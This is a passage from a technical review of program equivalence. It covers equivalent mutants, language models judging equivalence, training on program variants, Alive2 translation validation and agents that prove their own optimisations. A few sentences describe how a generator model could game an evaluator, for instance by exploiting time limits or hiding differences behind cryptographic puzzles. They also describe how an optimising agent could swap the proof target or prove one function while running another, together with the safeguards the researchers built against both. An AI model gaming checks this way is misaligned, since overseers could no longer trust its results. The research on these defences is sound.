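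*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) reports the most recent results. It tested five current models on 100 pairs of equivalent programs in each of two small invented programming languages. The first language uses unfamiliar symbols for ordinary operations. The second also runs the code in `if` statements and loops when the condition is false. GPT-6.1-Sol judged all 200 pairs correctly. Opus-5.5 got 99 right in the first language and 83 in the second, and GPT-6-Luna got 91 and 66. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B did better overall than either, with 98 and 96.

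This is a large improvement on the models of early 2025, although the benchmarks are too different for a direct comparison. But every pair was equivalent, so a judge that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. The experiment measured false rejects of whole programs and could not measure false accepts.

Wang and colleagues did measure false accepts on a smaller scale, by asking the models to write proofs and then judge individual claims from them. A solver refuted 411 of these claims, of which the models had accepted 27 (6.6%). Single claims are easier to judge than whole programs, so the rate for whole programs might be higher.

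A correct verdict may also rest on faulty reasoning. Opus-5.5 correctly judged that a program that draws the Mandelbrot set was equivalent to a faster version. Its explanation relied on the assumption that two variables had the same values in both programs each time the main loop began, but between pixels the original had already reset them to zero and the faster version had not. The mistake didn't affect the verdict because the faster version reset the variables before using them again, but the same mistake could hide a bug in another pair.

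### How well do people judge equivalence?

Datasets such as MutantBench depend heavily on human labels, so human errors affect both a detector's training and its score. Labelling is also slow. Straubinger and colleagues cite a team that spent six person-months classifying 1,230 mutants.

The researchers' own data come from Code Defenders, a game played in software-testing courses at the University of Passau between 2018 and 2022. Attackers write mutants of a Java class, and defenders write tests to kill them. If a mutant survives, a defender can challenge the attacker who wrote it, who must either write a test that kills it or accept that it is equivalent. Attackers accepted 1,000 mutants as equivalent, but according to the researchers, only 342 were.

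The game's rules probably made this result worse, because an author could not submit new mutants until the challenge was over, and accepting was the quickest way to end it. One class, `IntHashMap`, also accounts for 379 of the 658 wrong verdicts. Without that class, the players were still right only about half the time (287 right, 279 wrong).

For two other classes, players submitting a mutant had to say whether they meant it to be equivalent. They labelled more than 92% of the non-equivalent mutants correctly, but only 64% of the equivalent ones in one class and 54% in the other. These players knew what they had changed and had no challenge to escape.

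Students may be worse than professionals at identifying equivalent mutants, but experienced people also make mistakes. Kintis and colleagues describe an early study of Cobol programs in which people judged about 80% of mutants correctly, mistook an equivalent mutant for a killable one in 12% of cases, and made the opposite mistake in 8%.

A more recent example comes from *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for designing computer hardware. Its maintainer had excluded 72 mutants after reasoning in writing that each was equivalent to the original design, but 36 of them failed the benchmark's own tests. The other 36 passed but may still not be equivalent, so at least half of these expert labels were wrong.

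### Which labels are clean enough to train on?

"Not equivalent" is an easier label to get right than "equivalent", because a single test that kills the mutant proves it, and anyone can rerun that test to check.

Of the methods that take little effort, matching compiled programs gives the cleanest "equivalent" labels. Kintis and colleagues compared the compiled mutants of each function with each other as well as with the original, and found that 21% of the C mutants were duplicates of another mutant. These duplicates could enlarge a training dataset, because two matching mutants form an equivalent pair even if they contain a bug.

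The labels are clean, but the Java examples are repetitive. Of the 3,904 equivalent Java mutants in the same study, 3,770 came from a single mutation operator that inserts `++` or `--`. A model trained on them might learn little more than to ignore changes to variables that the program no longer uses. The C examples are more varied, with four operators each producing more than 1,000.

Verdicts from people or language models contain too many errors to be used as labels on their own. They are more useful for choosing which pairs to check further, because a test may then expose a false accept and a solver may confirm a correct one. How much the remaining errors harm training depends on how many there are and whether they are false accepts or false rejects.

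Pairs that no method can settle should stay unlabelled. Most of the surviving mutants that Delgado-Pérez and colleagues reviewed probably were not equivalent, so surviving the tests is not enough to label a mutant equivalent. Labelling every mutant "not equivalent" if its compiled file differs from the original's would also introduce errors. In the hand-labelled C collection, 23% of all mutants were equivalent and the compiler check missed most of them, so about one in six of these "not equivalent" labels would be wrong.

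A more basic limitation is that comparing compiled files can never give a code optimiser an example of a real speed-up, because a mutant whose compiled file matches the original's runs the same instructions.

EquiBench shows two ways to get equivalent pairs that can differ in speed. Its GPU pairs come from a compiler that can arrange one calculation in many ways, so they are equivalent if the compiler has no bugs and small rounding differences don't matter. Its assembly-language pairs come from a superoptimiser, a program that searches for a better sequence of instructions and then proves that the result is equivalent. In one pair, the original program counts the 1s in a binary number with a loop, and the new version does it with a single processor instruction. The assembly programs average only 14 lines, however, and both methods supply only optimisations that existing tools can make.

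## What have models been taught with equivalent program variants?

Most models trained on equivalent programs have learned to recognise that two programs do the same thing, while far fewer have learned to write a faster one. In the earliest work, researchers avoided having to check equivalence by creating the programs themselves, using rewrites that can't change what a program does.

### Learning to ignore how a program is written

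In *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (2020), Jain, Jain and colleagues applied random selections of eleven automatic rewrites to 1.8 million JavaScript functions. The rewrites included renaming variables, deleting code that has no effect and working out constant expressions in advance. Ten of them always preserve behaviour, but the eleventh drops lines and may change it.

They then trained a model, ContraCode, to give similar embeddings to two variants of the same function and different embeddings to variants of different functions. If q is the embedding of one variant, k⁺ that of its partner and each k⁻ that of an unrelated function, training reduces

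loss = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/t) / (exp(q·k⁺/t) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/t)) ]

Here q·k is large when two embeddings point the same way, and t is a constant. The loss is small if the model can pick out the partner from more than 100,000 unrelated functions.

The researchers tested whether ContraCode could recognise when two human-written JavaScript programs solved the same problem. The score is the chance that the model rates a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching pair, so guessing gives 50%. ContraCode scored 75.7%, a model trained to fill in hidden pieces of code scored 74.0%, and a network with random weights scored 72.3%. The difference was much larger when an adversary chose edits that didn't change what the programs did but were meant to mislead the models. In the harshest version, ContraCode still scored 58.3%, while the fill-in model scored 4.5%. The training had therefore made ContraCode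 resistant to superficial edits, but had barely improved its ability to recognise when two people had solved the same problem in different ways.

ContraCode's training also didn't require it to detect small bugs, because its non-matching examples were unrelated functions. In *Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts*, Ding, Buratti and colleagues (2021) gave each function an equivalent variant, made by renaming or reordering, as a matching example and a variant with an injected bug as a non-matching one. They made some of the bugs by replacing one comparison operator with another, a standard mutation. They assumed, without checking, that these edits changed the program's behaviour. But changing `>` to `>=` in `larger` doesn't change its behaviour, so some of the "buggy" examples were probably equivalent mutants with the wrong label.

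The results were mixed. On one set of vulnerable and safe functions, the F1 score was 36.9% without variants, 42.6% with equivalent variants, and 44.2% with both equivalent variants and near misses. On another set, adding near misses slightly lowered accuracy, from 64.4% to 63.6%. In a test of finding programs that solve the same problem, the model trained without any variants did best. Ding and colleagues suggest that their rewrites did not resemble the ways real solutions differ. An optimiser would face the same difficulty, because switching to a faster algorithm changes much more of a program than renaming a variable does.

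### Games with slightly different programs

A game between two models can produce harder examples than fixed rewrites do. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) describes a game in which a generator is given a program and must write a similar one, along with an input on which the two behave differently. The generator loses if running both programs on that input gives matching results. An evaluator then sees both programs, but not the input, and wins if it finds any input on which their results differ.

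In one example, a function for Fibonacci numbers begins with `if n <= 0: return 0`, and the generator changes `<=` to `==`. Both versions return the same results for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Given −1, the original returns 0, while the mutant keeps calling itself until Python or the time limit stops it. The mutant would be equivalent if negative inputs were not allowed.

The game needs no proofs, because a single input is enough to show that two programs differ. However, the evaluator never sees an equivalent pair, so it could learn to always answer "no" when prompted to judge whether two programs are equivalent.

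The generator trains mainly on pairs that the evaluator gets wrong at least half the time, and the evaluator trains on its own correct answers. The generator could exploit a fixed time limit by writing a program that waits until the limit has passed, so the researchers vary the limit at random between 2.5 and 5.5 seconds. It could also hide the difference between two programs behind a cryptographic puzzle that the evaluator cannot solve. To prevent this, the researchers recommend asking for pairs that the evaluator solves about 30% of the time, although their own generator never became strong enough to make this necessary.

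After one round of training, GPT-4o mini found an input that separated the two programs in 91.7% of pairs made from new programs, up from 88.4%. The skill hardly carried over to other tasks. Accuracy rose from 82.43% to 82.51% at recognising security fixes in Python, and from 55.2% to 55.6% at recognising vulnerable C and C++ functions. On a test with deliberately swapped function names, GPT-4o mini improved from 1.65% to 5.35%, but GPT-4.1 nano fell from 2.8% to 2.5%.

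An earlier version of the experiment had seemed to help GPT-4.1 nano as well, raising its score on swapped names to 7.4%. The researchers then found a bug in their checker. It compared Python lists by whether they were the same object in memory rather than by their contents, so it could treat two identical answers as different. It also accepted inputs that were invalid for the original program. As a result, some pairs were labelled "different" in the training data without evidence that they differed. The model trained on this data did worse than the untrained model on both security tests, and its apparent gain on swapped names disappeared after the correction.

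*Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (Poon and Miceli Barone, 2026) added equivalent pairs to the game. The programs are in Haskell, and for each equivalent pair the generator, a model with 7 billion parameters, had to write a proof that the tool Liquid Haskell would accept. It rarely managed this, and most rounds yielded hundreds of non-equivalent pairs but fewer than ten equivalent ones.

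Those few equivalent pairs seem to have helped. Training on 937 pairs of both kinds gave better judgements of equivalence than training on 1,839 non-equivalent pairs. This is plausible, because an evaluator trained only on non-equivalent pairs has no example in which "equivalent" is the right answer. But the comparison that held the amount of data constant used only about 150 pairs on each side, and the researchers warn that such small samples may be unrepresentative.

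Accuracy on EquiBench rose by as much as 13.3 percentage points, with the large gains on contest programs that had renamed variables or different algorithms. It rose little or not at all on the GPU and assembly pairs, the ones that real optimisation tools had produced.

### Rewarding tests that kill mutants

Mutants can also train a model to write tests, and better tests would make a better equivalence checker for an optimiser. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, use GRPO to train a model that writes tests one after another. Each test runs on the original program and on the mutants that earlier tests have not killed. The reward for a test depends on the outcome:

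- If the test fails on the original program, it is wrong and the model receives a penalty.
- If it passes and kills new mutants, the reward rises with the number killed.
- If it passes but kills nothing new, the model receives a penalty that grows from about 0.55 for the first test to 1.36 for the tenth.

On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the trained model's tests killed 74.0% of mutants. CodeRM-8B, the model it started from, killed 45.5% with more tests. The gain was smaller in a practical use of the tests, choosing among ten candidate solutions. The choice was correct for 48.8% of problems with the new tests and 45.7% with CodeRM-8B's. The reference solution passed the new tests only 74.9% of the time, so using them to check equivalence would reject many correct optimisations.

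The more recent *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write all its tests at once and credits each test for the mutants it is the first to kill. On a different benchmark, this model outperformed MIST-RL, killing 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests, while MIST-RL killed 31.3% with 4.7.

In this kind of training, an unrecognised equivalent mutant is a target that no test can kill. Zhu and colleagues screen for such mutants only with simple rules, such as requiring that a changed constant has a new value. Their tool also changes `<` to `<=`, the kind of edit that produced the equivalent mutant of `larger`. If that mutant were the only one left alive, `larger(4, 4)` would be a sensible next test because it checks a boundary case, but it would kill nothing and the model would receive a penalty. If this happens often, the model may learn to write fewer boundary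 tests. Only a bad test, such as one that fails at random, can seem to kill an equivalent mutant.

An appendix describes a time-saving shortcut in which the system scores tests only against mutants that have already caused a failure in a preliminary check. If the check is reliable, this removes every equivalent mutant. But it also removes any subtle bug that the check misses, and the model most needs to practise on subtle bugs.

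The harm equivalent mutants do to training also depends on how the reward is calculated. Huang and colleagues reward the share of mutants killed. If one mutant in ten is equivalent, even perfect tests score only 0.9, but that maximum is the same for every set of tests for that function. GRPO compares those sets with each other, so it still ranks them correctly.

A bonus for killing every mutant is much more fragile, because a single equivalent mutant makes it unattainable. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses such a bonus to train an agent that fixes bugs and writes tests for its own fixes. Mutation operators and a separate model produce variants of each fix, and the agent earns the bonus if its test catches all the faulty ones. Before scoring, the system discards any variant that passes a trusted set of tests hidden from the agent, so the agent doesn't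 lose the bonus over variants that no test could catch. The researchers note that passing these tests doesn't prove equivalence, so some discarded variants may contain real bugs that the agent gets no credit for catching.

After this training, the agent's tests rejected 87.4% of incorrect fixes, up from 73.0%, and accepted more of the correct ones. Rewarding only correct fixes gave about a third of that improvement, so the variants seem to have helped.

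### Why equivalence gives no direction

None of this training teaches a model which of two equivalent programs is faster. Equivalence is symmetrical, so the slow version of `count_top` and the version that stores the maximum get the same label in either order. A model trained to rewrite one program in each pair as the other, with the order chosen at random, would see as many slowdowns as speed-ups.

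Contrastive training can remove information about speed, because it pushes the model to give equivalent programs the same embedding. If it succeeded completely, any running time predicted from the embedding would be the same for a slow program and its faster equivalent. Real embeddings are never quite identical, so some information about speed may survive.

Learning more about what a program does may not help either. *Investigating Execution-Aware Language Models for Code Optimization* (2025) reports that models trained to predict details of a program's execution, such as which lines run and what values the variables take, became no better at optimising code. The share of correct programs fell from 18.75% to about 15% with training on variable values. This is weak support for the argument, since the extra training may have harmed other skills.

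A speed label determines which of two equivalent programs should be the input in a training example and which should be the output. If program A takes 10 milliseconds and its equivalent B takes 2, the example should run from A to B, with a speed-up of 5. Researchers can leave out pairs with a speed-up near 1, since those rewrites gain little. A model can also learn from the size of the speed-up which changes are worth trying first. *A Data-driven Analysis of Code Optimizations* (2025) describes a large collection of synthetic programs and sequences of transformations. A model trained on this data learned to predict speed-ups and guided a search for faster versions of programs it had not seen.

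### Pairs with a faster side

Compilers are a convenient source of training pairs that match unoptimised code with its optimised version. In *IR-OptSet*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) collected 170,000 samples from open-source projects, choosing programs that trigger many different optimisations. The samples are in the intermediate language that LLVM, a widely used compiler system, translates programs into before optimising them. Models learn both to analyse the code and to write the optimised version.

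Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on this data, and all of them became more accurate. In 64 test cases, code from one of them, a model with 7 billion parameters, ran faster than the output of LLVM's `-O3` setting. These cases are exceptions, since the data mainly teaches models to imitate a compiler. *Beyond Pass-by-Pass Optimization* (2026) criticises this kind of training because the model has to guess the intended optimisation and carry it out exactly in one step. *LLM VeriOpt* (2026) describes a model for the same intermediate language, trained with a reward that includes verdicts from a formal verification tool.

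Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization*, take the opposite approach and keep only optimisations that a compiler misses. Their benchmark, PatternBench, has 1,244 tasks, each with a slow C program and a faster one written by hand. The slow programs contain inefficiencies such as repeated calculations, poor algorithms and unsuitable data structures, and more than half the tasks combine several.

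The researchers compile both programs in each pair with gcc's `-O2` setting, measure their speed, and keep the pair only if the fast program is still measurably faster. Without this step, a model could get credit for a change that gcc would have made anyway. The filter removes every pair that Trivial Compiler Equivalence would accept, such as `return x` and `return x++`. A C version of `count_top` might stay in, because if the function that finds the maximum is in another file, gcc can't determine whether skipping a call would change the program's behaviour, so it has to keep every call.

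The researchers ran the filter without link-time optimisation, which lets gcc look across files, so some of the speed gaps might disappear in a build that uses it. The filter also measures only speed, so the loop-doubling mutant that López and colleagues found would pass easily, although it isn't equivalent to the original. PatternBench checks each model's rewrite separately, by testing it on nine kinds of input.

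Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on pairs from the benchmark and tested them on held-out pairs. In the table, an attempt succeeds if the program passes the tests and an automatic check finds the intended optimisation in the code.

| Model | Success before | Success after | Speed-up before | Speed-up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 29% | 96% | 2.3× | 18.0× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 68% | 95% | 9.7× | 15.7× |
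| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 65% | 89% | – | about the same |

These gains are large, but the held-back pairs were new variants of patterns that the models had trained on. The researchers report that the improvement was concentrated in those patterns, and they do not claim that the models learned to optimise code in general. The smallest model's score also suggests that the gains were specific to those patterns, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters is unlikely to have become a better general optimiser than Claude Opus 4.7. That was the best of 29 models without this training on the full benchmark, where it succeeded in 70% of attempts even though the prompt named the optimisation to make.

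Naming the optimisation raised the average success rate across 22 models only from 35.5% to 45.6%. The models still failed more often than they succeeded, so they also need examples of how to carry out the change.

### Has anyone trained an optimiser on mutants?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a code optimiser directly on mutants from a mutation-testing tool. Shu and colleagues trained on such mutants, but their models judge equivalence and don't write code. Mohsin and colleagues used mutation operators to train a model that does write code, but it fixes bugs, and they discarded any variant that might be equivalent.

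The fine-tuning by Lu and colleagues comes closest to training an optimiser on equivalent mutants. Each training pair contains two programs that are meant to behave the same, one measurably faster than the other, and the model learns to turn the slower one into the faster one. The only difference is that people wrote the programs instead of generating them with a mutation tool.

Mutation operators designed to slow programs down, such as those of Delgado-Pérez and colleagues, could generate such pairs automatically. Judging by the PatternBench results, a model trained to undo these slowdowns would probably learn to fix those kinds of slowness and little else.

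## How far can equivalence checks certify an optimisation written by a model?

A model that rewrites programs for speed will sometimes break them, so each rewrite needs a check before anyone relies on it. Compiler developers have the same problem with ordinary optimisers, and one way they address it is translation validation. They compare each program the optimiser produces with the original, instead of proving that the optimiser is always right. This also works for a language model, because the check needs only the two programs.

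Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, describe a tool that does this for LLVM's intermediate language. It takes a function before and after optimisation and works as follows:

1. Read both functions. If one of them breaks the rules of the language, the rewrite is invalid.
2. Replace each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body.
3. Turn each function into a formula that gives its result for any input.
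4. Ask a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, for an input on which the new function does something the old one was not allowed to do.
5. If the solver finds such an input, reject the rewrite and report the input as a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, accept the rewrite.

If the solver runs out of time or memory, or if Alive2 has no formula for an instruction, the verdict is inconclusive. Alive2's developers ran it on LLVM's unit tests and reported 47 new bugs in the compiler.

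### Why the check runs in one direction

Suppose a function computes (x × 2) / 2 and a rewrite of it returns x, where x is an 8-bit number from 0 to 255 and results that don't fit wrap around. For x = 128, doubling gives 256, which wraps to 0, so the original returns 0. The rewrite returns 128, so Alive2 would reject it.

LLVM also has multiplications marked as never overflowing. If one does overflow, its result is "poison", LLVM's marker for a meaningless value. With such a multiplication, the original has no meaningful result for x = 128, so the rewrite may return anything there. Both functions return x for 0 to 127, so the same rewrite is now valid. C compilers use this reasoning too. The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler can simplify `x * 2 / 2` to `x` if `x` is an `int`, but not if it is an `unsigned int`.

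The relation that Alive2 checks is therefore refinement, meaning that the new program does only what the old one was allowed to do. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, explain that they chose it over equivalence because compilers often change what code means in ways the language permits. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement by three rules that must hold for every input:

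- If the old function does something immediately undefined, such as dividing by zero, the new one may do anything.
- If the old function returns poison, the new one may return any value, but must not do anything immediately undefined.
- If the old function returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value.

If nothing undefined can happen, refinement and equivalence are the same. Otherwise, refinement may hold in only one direction. For example, replacing x with the no-overflow version of (x × 2) / 2 fails because, for an input of 128, the old function returns 128 and the new one returns poison. *Alive2 Part 3* shows that a compiler may always replace x + x with a shift that doubles x, but may not generally do the reverse. The reverse can fail because LLVM has a value called undef, which can be a different number each time the program uses it. If x is undef, x + x can be odd,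 but the shifted value is always even.

Training data can therefore include a refinement pair only in the order the checker approved, and that order may not make the code faster. For example, deleting the no-overflow promise from a multiplication is always a valid refinement, but it can prevent later compiler optimisations.

Refinement checks can also pass trivially. In June 2025 a contributor to LLVM supported a proposed optimisation with an Alive2 proof that used fixed constants. Zheng (2025), in *[InstCombine] Fold max(max(x, c1) &lt;&lt; c2, c3) —&gt; max(x &lt;&lt; c2, c3)*, replied that with those constants both functions returned poison, so any rewrite would have passed. The proof was correct for those constants but was not evidence that the general rule was correct.

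### Where the solver stops

Alive2 can accept a wrong program mainly because it unrolls loops only up to a fixed bound. López and colleagues found a loop-doubling mutant that first fails on a string of 31 digits, for which the original function runs its loop more than 500 million times. No practical bound is that high, so a bounded check would never reach that input. Lopes and colleagues designed Alive2 to avoid false alarms and accept that it misses some bugs.

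Memory accesses make the solver's work harder. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model* that, without further information, a checker must assume each access could touch any object in memory, so the number of cases grows quickly. Multiplication and division are also hard, because the solver turns them into large circuits of true-or-false values. Liao and colleagues used Alive2 to try to confirm that (x / y) × y is never greater than x for unsigned 32-bit numbers, where division drops the remainder. This is plainly true, but Alive2 had not produced an answer after two hours.

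Alive2 also compares functions one pair at a time. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the tool doesn't support optimisations that span several functions. It therefore can't check a rewrite whose correctness depends on what another function does.

### Checking loops that a model has rewritten

Vectorisation means rewriting a loop to use instructions that each process several numbers at once. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to vectorise 149 small loops written in C. They ran each result on random arrays and discarded those with wrong outputs, allowing up to 100 attempts per loop. They checked the rest with Alive2. If the check was inconclusive, they unrolled the loop themselves and tried again, and after that they tried checking one array position at a time.

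| Check | Programs checked | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on random arrays | 149 | – | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Alive2, loop unrolled first | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Alive2, one array position at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |

Alive2 accepted 57 of the 149 programs (38.2%). It rejected 37 of the 125 that had passed the tests. In one of these, the original loop read from an array `c` only under a certain condition, while GPT-4's version read from it every time. That could cause undefined behaviour, which random tests don't always reveal. The accepted programs ran up to 9.4 times as fast as code from standard compilers, though some were slower.

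To get these verdicts, Taneja and colleagues had to assume that different arrays never overlap in memory and that the number of passes through the original loop is a multiple of the number of elements processed at once, usually eight. They also checked only one pass of the vectorised loop.

One of the accepted programs can leave some array elements uncomputed. The original multiplies the first element of an array by 2, the second by 4, the third by 6 and so on. GPT-4's version, as printed in the paper, handles eight elements at a time and stops when fewer than eight remain, so it never computes the last two elements of a ten-element array. Alive2 still proved it equivalent because the check assumed that the number of elements was a multiple of eight. Anyone using this program would first have to add code for the leftover elements, and the proof wouldn't cover that code.

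### What to do with undecided cases

A compiler can defer some checks until run time. One chain of verification first discards code with syntax errors or wrong test outputs, then tries Alive2, and inserts a run-time check into code that Alive2 can't settle. A prototype in LLVM increased the coverage of vectorisation by 13.9% over LLVM's own optimiser and 10.6% over gcc's. A run-time check covers only the current input, so it doesn't require a proof for every possible input. But it uses up some of the time that the optimisation saves, so the prototype runs checks in parallel and in batches to reduce the overhead.

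Another option is to ask a language model to judge equivalence. *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on a formal tool's past verdicts to predict the verdict where the tool struggles. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent system, T-LLM, which combines CBMC, a bounded checker for C, with a language model as judge. Its reported false-acceptance rate is 33.8%. That is far too high for the verdicts to count as certificates, whether it is a share of the faulty rewrites or of the accepted ones.

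Models can also cause errors when they prepare the input to a sound checker. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), an agent translated programs into C, wrote C versions of the library functions they used and passed everything to CBMC. CBMC found real faults in 65 of 103 buggy mutants, but another seven of its counterexamples were false. The most common cause was a wrong precondition, the statement of which inputs a program has to handle. If the model gets this wrong, even a perfect solver will check the wrong set of inputs.

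### Small rewrites are easier to certify

Alive2 is most useful for peephole optimisations, which replace a few neighbouring instructions with fewer or faster ones. *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to look for optimisations that LLVM misses. The system takes short sequences from code that LLVM has already optimised and prompts a language model to improve them. It discards any proposal that is identical to the original or less efficient, and sends the rest to Alive2. If Alive2 finds a counterexample, the system passes it to the model for one more attempt.

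In one known example, the code limits a number to the range 0 to 255. LLVM's version caps the number at 255, separately checks whether the original was negative, and then chooses between the capped value and 0. The better version replaces negative numbers with 0, then caps the result at 255, which takes three operations instead of four.

The system found up to 22 of 25 missed optimisations that people had already reported to LLVM. Souper and Minotaur, two superoptimisers that don't use language models, found 15 and 3. Over eleven months, the system also found 62 new missed optimisations. LLVM's developers confirmed 28 of these and had already fixed another 13. These samples are small, but they suggest that a model can find good optimisations even if many of its proposals are bad, provided that a reliable checker removes the bad ones.

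Mukherjee and Regehr describe a similar system in *Iago*, but found that showing the model counterexamples didn't help. They had more success when they kept the structure of a wrong proposal and used a solver to replace its constants with ones that made it correct. Of the optimisations this system found, 35.7% were new, although it found 7.4% fewer in total than Souper.

Even a rewrite that has been proved correct may not be faster. Mukherjee and Regehr give the example of replacing 31 − x with the exclusive-or of x and 31, when the subtraction is promised not to overflow. The promise means that x is at most 31, and 31 is 11111 in binary, so both operations flip the last five bits of x. On a RISC-V processor the new version takes one instruction. On an x86-64 processor it takes two, because the processor must first copy the value, so the gain may disappear.

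A proof can also cover a whole family of programs. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, used language models to turn single rewrites into general rules and Alive2 to check the results. For example, ((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57 can be rewritten as (x AND 94) XOR 53. The general rule rewrites ((x XOR A) AND B) XOR C as (x AND B) XOR ((A AND B) XOR C), for any constants A, B and C. The system generalised 90 of 102 rewrites. It generalised 74 of the 81 that used only integers, compared with 35 for an older tool, Hydra. A rule like this could generate any number of training pairs from a single proof, though they would all demonstrate the same optimisation.

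Certification can make a model's rewrites more conservative. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate a conventional optimiser called Wyvern, with Alive2 checking each answer. The model produced reliable but conservative rewrites and did not outperform Wyvern.

### Having a model write the proof

Language models can now write proofs that solvers fail to find. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, a system based on GPT-5.5 and Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, so if the model makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof instead of issuing a false certificate.

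Trivet divides each problem into cases and settles the routine ones itself, such as those where the old function returns poison. GPT-5.5 tries to prove the rest, while another copy of the model looks for a counterexample. Trivet stops as soon as the kernel accepts either a proof or a refutation. On 148 LLVM rewrites, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones.

Trivet handles loops by induction instead of unrolling them. In one of its examples, the original program divides n by a and then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The rewrite divides n by a × b. If n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the original gets 33, subtracts 4 eight times and returns 8. The rewrite computes 100 / 12, drops the remainder and also returns 8.

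The proof uses the fact that the number of subtractions already made plus the number still possible never changes. In the example, this total is 0 + 8 at the start, 1 + 7 after one pass and 8 + 0 at the end. The model has to prove that the total equals n / (a × b) at the start and that each pass leaves it unchanged. The result then holds for any number of passes.

The one invalid rewrite that Trivet couldn't settle replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. If x is poison and n is 0, the loop never uses x and returns 0, but the product is poison. The model used up its five attempts without finding this input, so the verdict was inconclusive.

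Liao and colleagues also ran Alive2 on the 30 valid rewrites that had no loops and used fixed number sizes. It proved 20 of them, each within two hours, while Trivet proved all 30. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because they had chosen half of the 30 for being hard for Alive2. On the easy half, Alive2 took less than a second per rewrite and Trivet typically took almost eight minutes.

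The average proof for code without loops cost about $1.47, and the average counterexample $0.08. These checks are cheap for a permanent change to a compiler, but expensive for training a model that writes thousands of programs. Trivet also handles only integer instructions, so it could not have checked the array loops that GPT-4 vectorised.

### Optimisers that prove their own rewrites

Ye and colleagues gave a single agent a function f written in Lean and required it to return a faster function f′, together with a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every allowed x. The existing function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. But if f has a bug, f′ must have it too.

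One task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. In the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, one such subsequence is 3, 4, 5, so the answer is 3. The original function tries both taking and skipping each number. For 30 numbers in increasing order, it tries about a billion combinations.

The agent's version works backwards through the list and records, for each number, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts there. For the same example, it records 1 for the 5, 2 for the 2, 2 for the 4, 3 for the 1 and 3 for the 3. It only has to look through the existing entries to make each new one, so a list of 30 takes fewer than 500 look-ups in total. This version was about 4,468 times faster on the test inputs.

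The proof is harder than the program because the two functions store different things. The original stores the last number it took, while the new version stores a table with an entry for each position. The agent connected them with a lemma, an intermediate result that the rest of the proof builds on. The lemma states that for every remaining part of the list and every possible last number, the table gives the same length as the original's search.

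Ye and colleagues insert each submission into a fresh copy of the code, in which the original function is unchanged, so that the agent can't change what it has to prove. They reject unfinished proofs and extra assumptions. They also forbid a Lean feature that would let the agent prove one function correct and run another.

The agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, produced faster proved versions of 156 of 189 short functions. It failed to speed up 54 functions on the first attempt, but succeeded with 21 of those on the second. Most gains were small, with a median speed-up of 1.117 times, counting functions without an improvement as 1. The largest speed-up, 128,292 times, came from using a formula instead of a loop to sum a series. Many of the original functions were easy to improve because their programmers had aimed for correctness, not speed.

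Some of the 156 improvements may be timing noise. Any measured speed-up above 1 counted as an improvement, and when PIE timed identical programs, the average apparent speed-up was 1.12. Ye and colleagues timed more carefully, with nine trials per pair in alternating order. In any case, 71 functions became more than 1.25 times faster, including 38 that became more than twice as fast.

An agent can still use specialised code when equality is required on every input. If its fast version is correct only for inputs with some property, the agent can add a check that selects the fast version for those inputs and the original for all others. For the faster `count_top`, this would be a check for an empty list. The agent then has to prove equality only for non-empty lists, and each call runs one extra check.

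A failed proof attempt, like a solver timeout, doesn't show that a rewrite is wrong. The agent has to decide whether to keep working on the proof, look for a mistake in the program or settle for a simpler change. Ye and colleagues haven't yet measured how this affects which optimisations the agent tries. Stronger models will probably be able to prove more ambitious ones.

### From the proof to the program people use

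Few real applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues also built a system that translates C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. They applied it to 40 projects, gave 17 of the resulting ports to the optimising agent, and let it choose which functions to improve. The agent produced 92 proved rewrites, all faster than the Lean functions they replaced. The researchers then timed 51 realistic uses of the applications, and 47 became faster. In the table, a speed above 1 means that the program named first is faster.

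| Comparison | Functions faster | Median speed | Uses faster | Median speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised port against port | 92 of 92 | 1.402 | 47 of 51 | 1.077 |
| Port against original | 12 of 92 | 0.120 | 3 of 51 | 0.158 |
| Optimised port against original | 15 of 92 | 0.217 | 3 of 51 | 0.160 |

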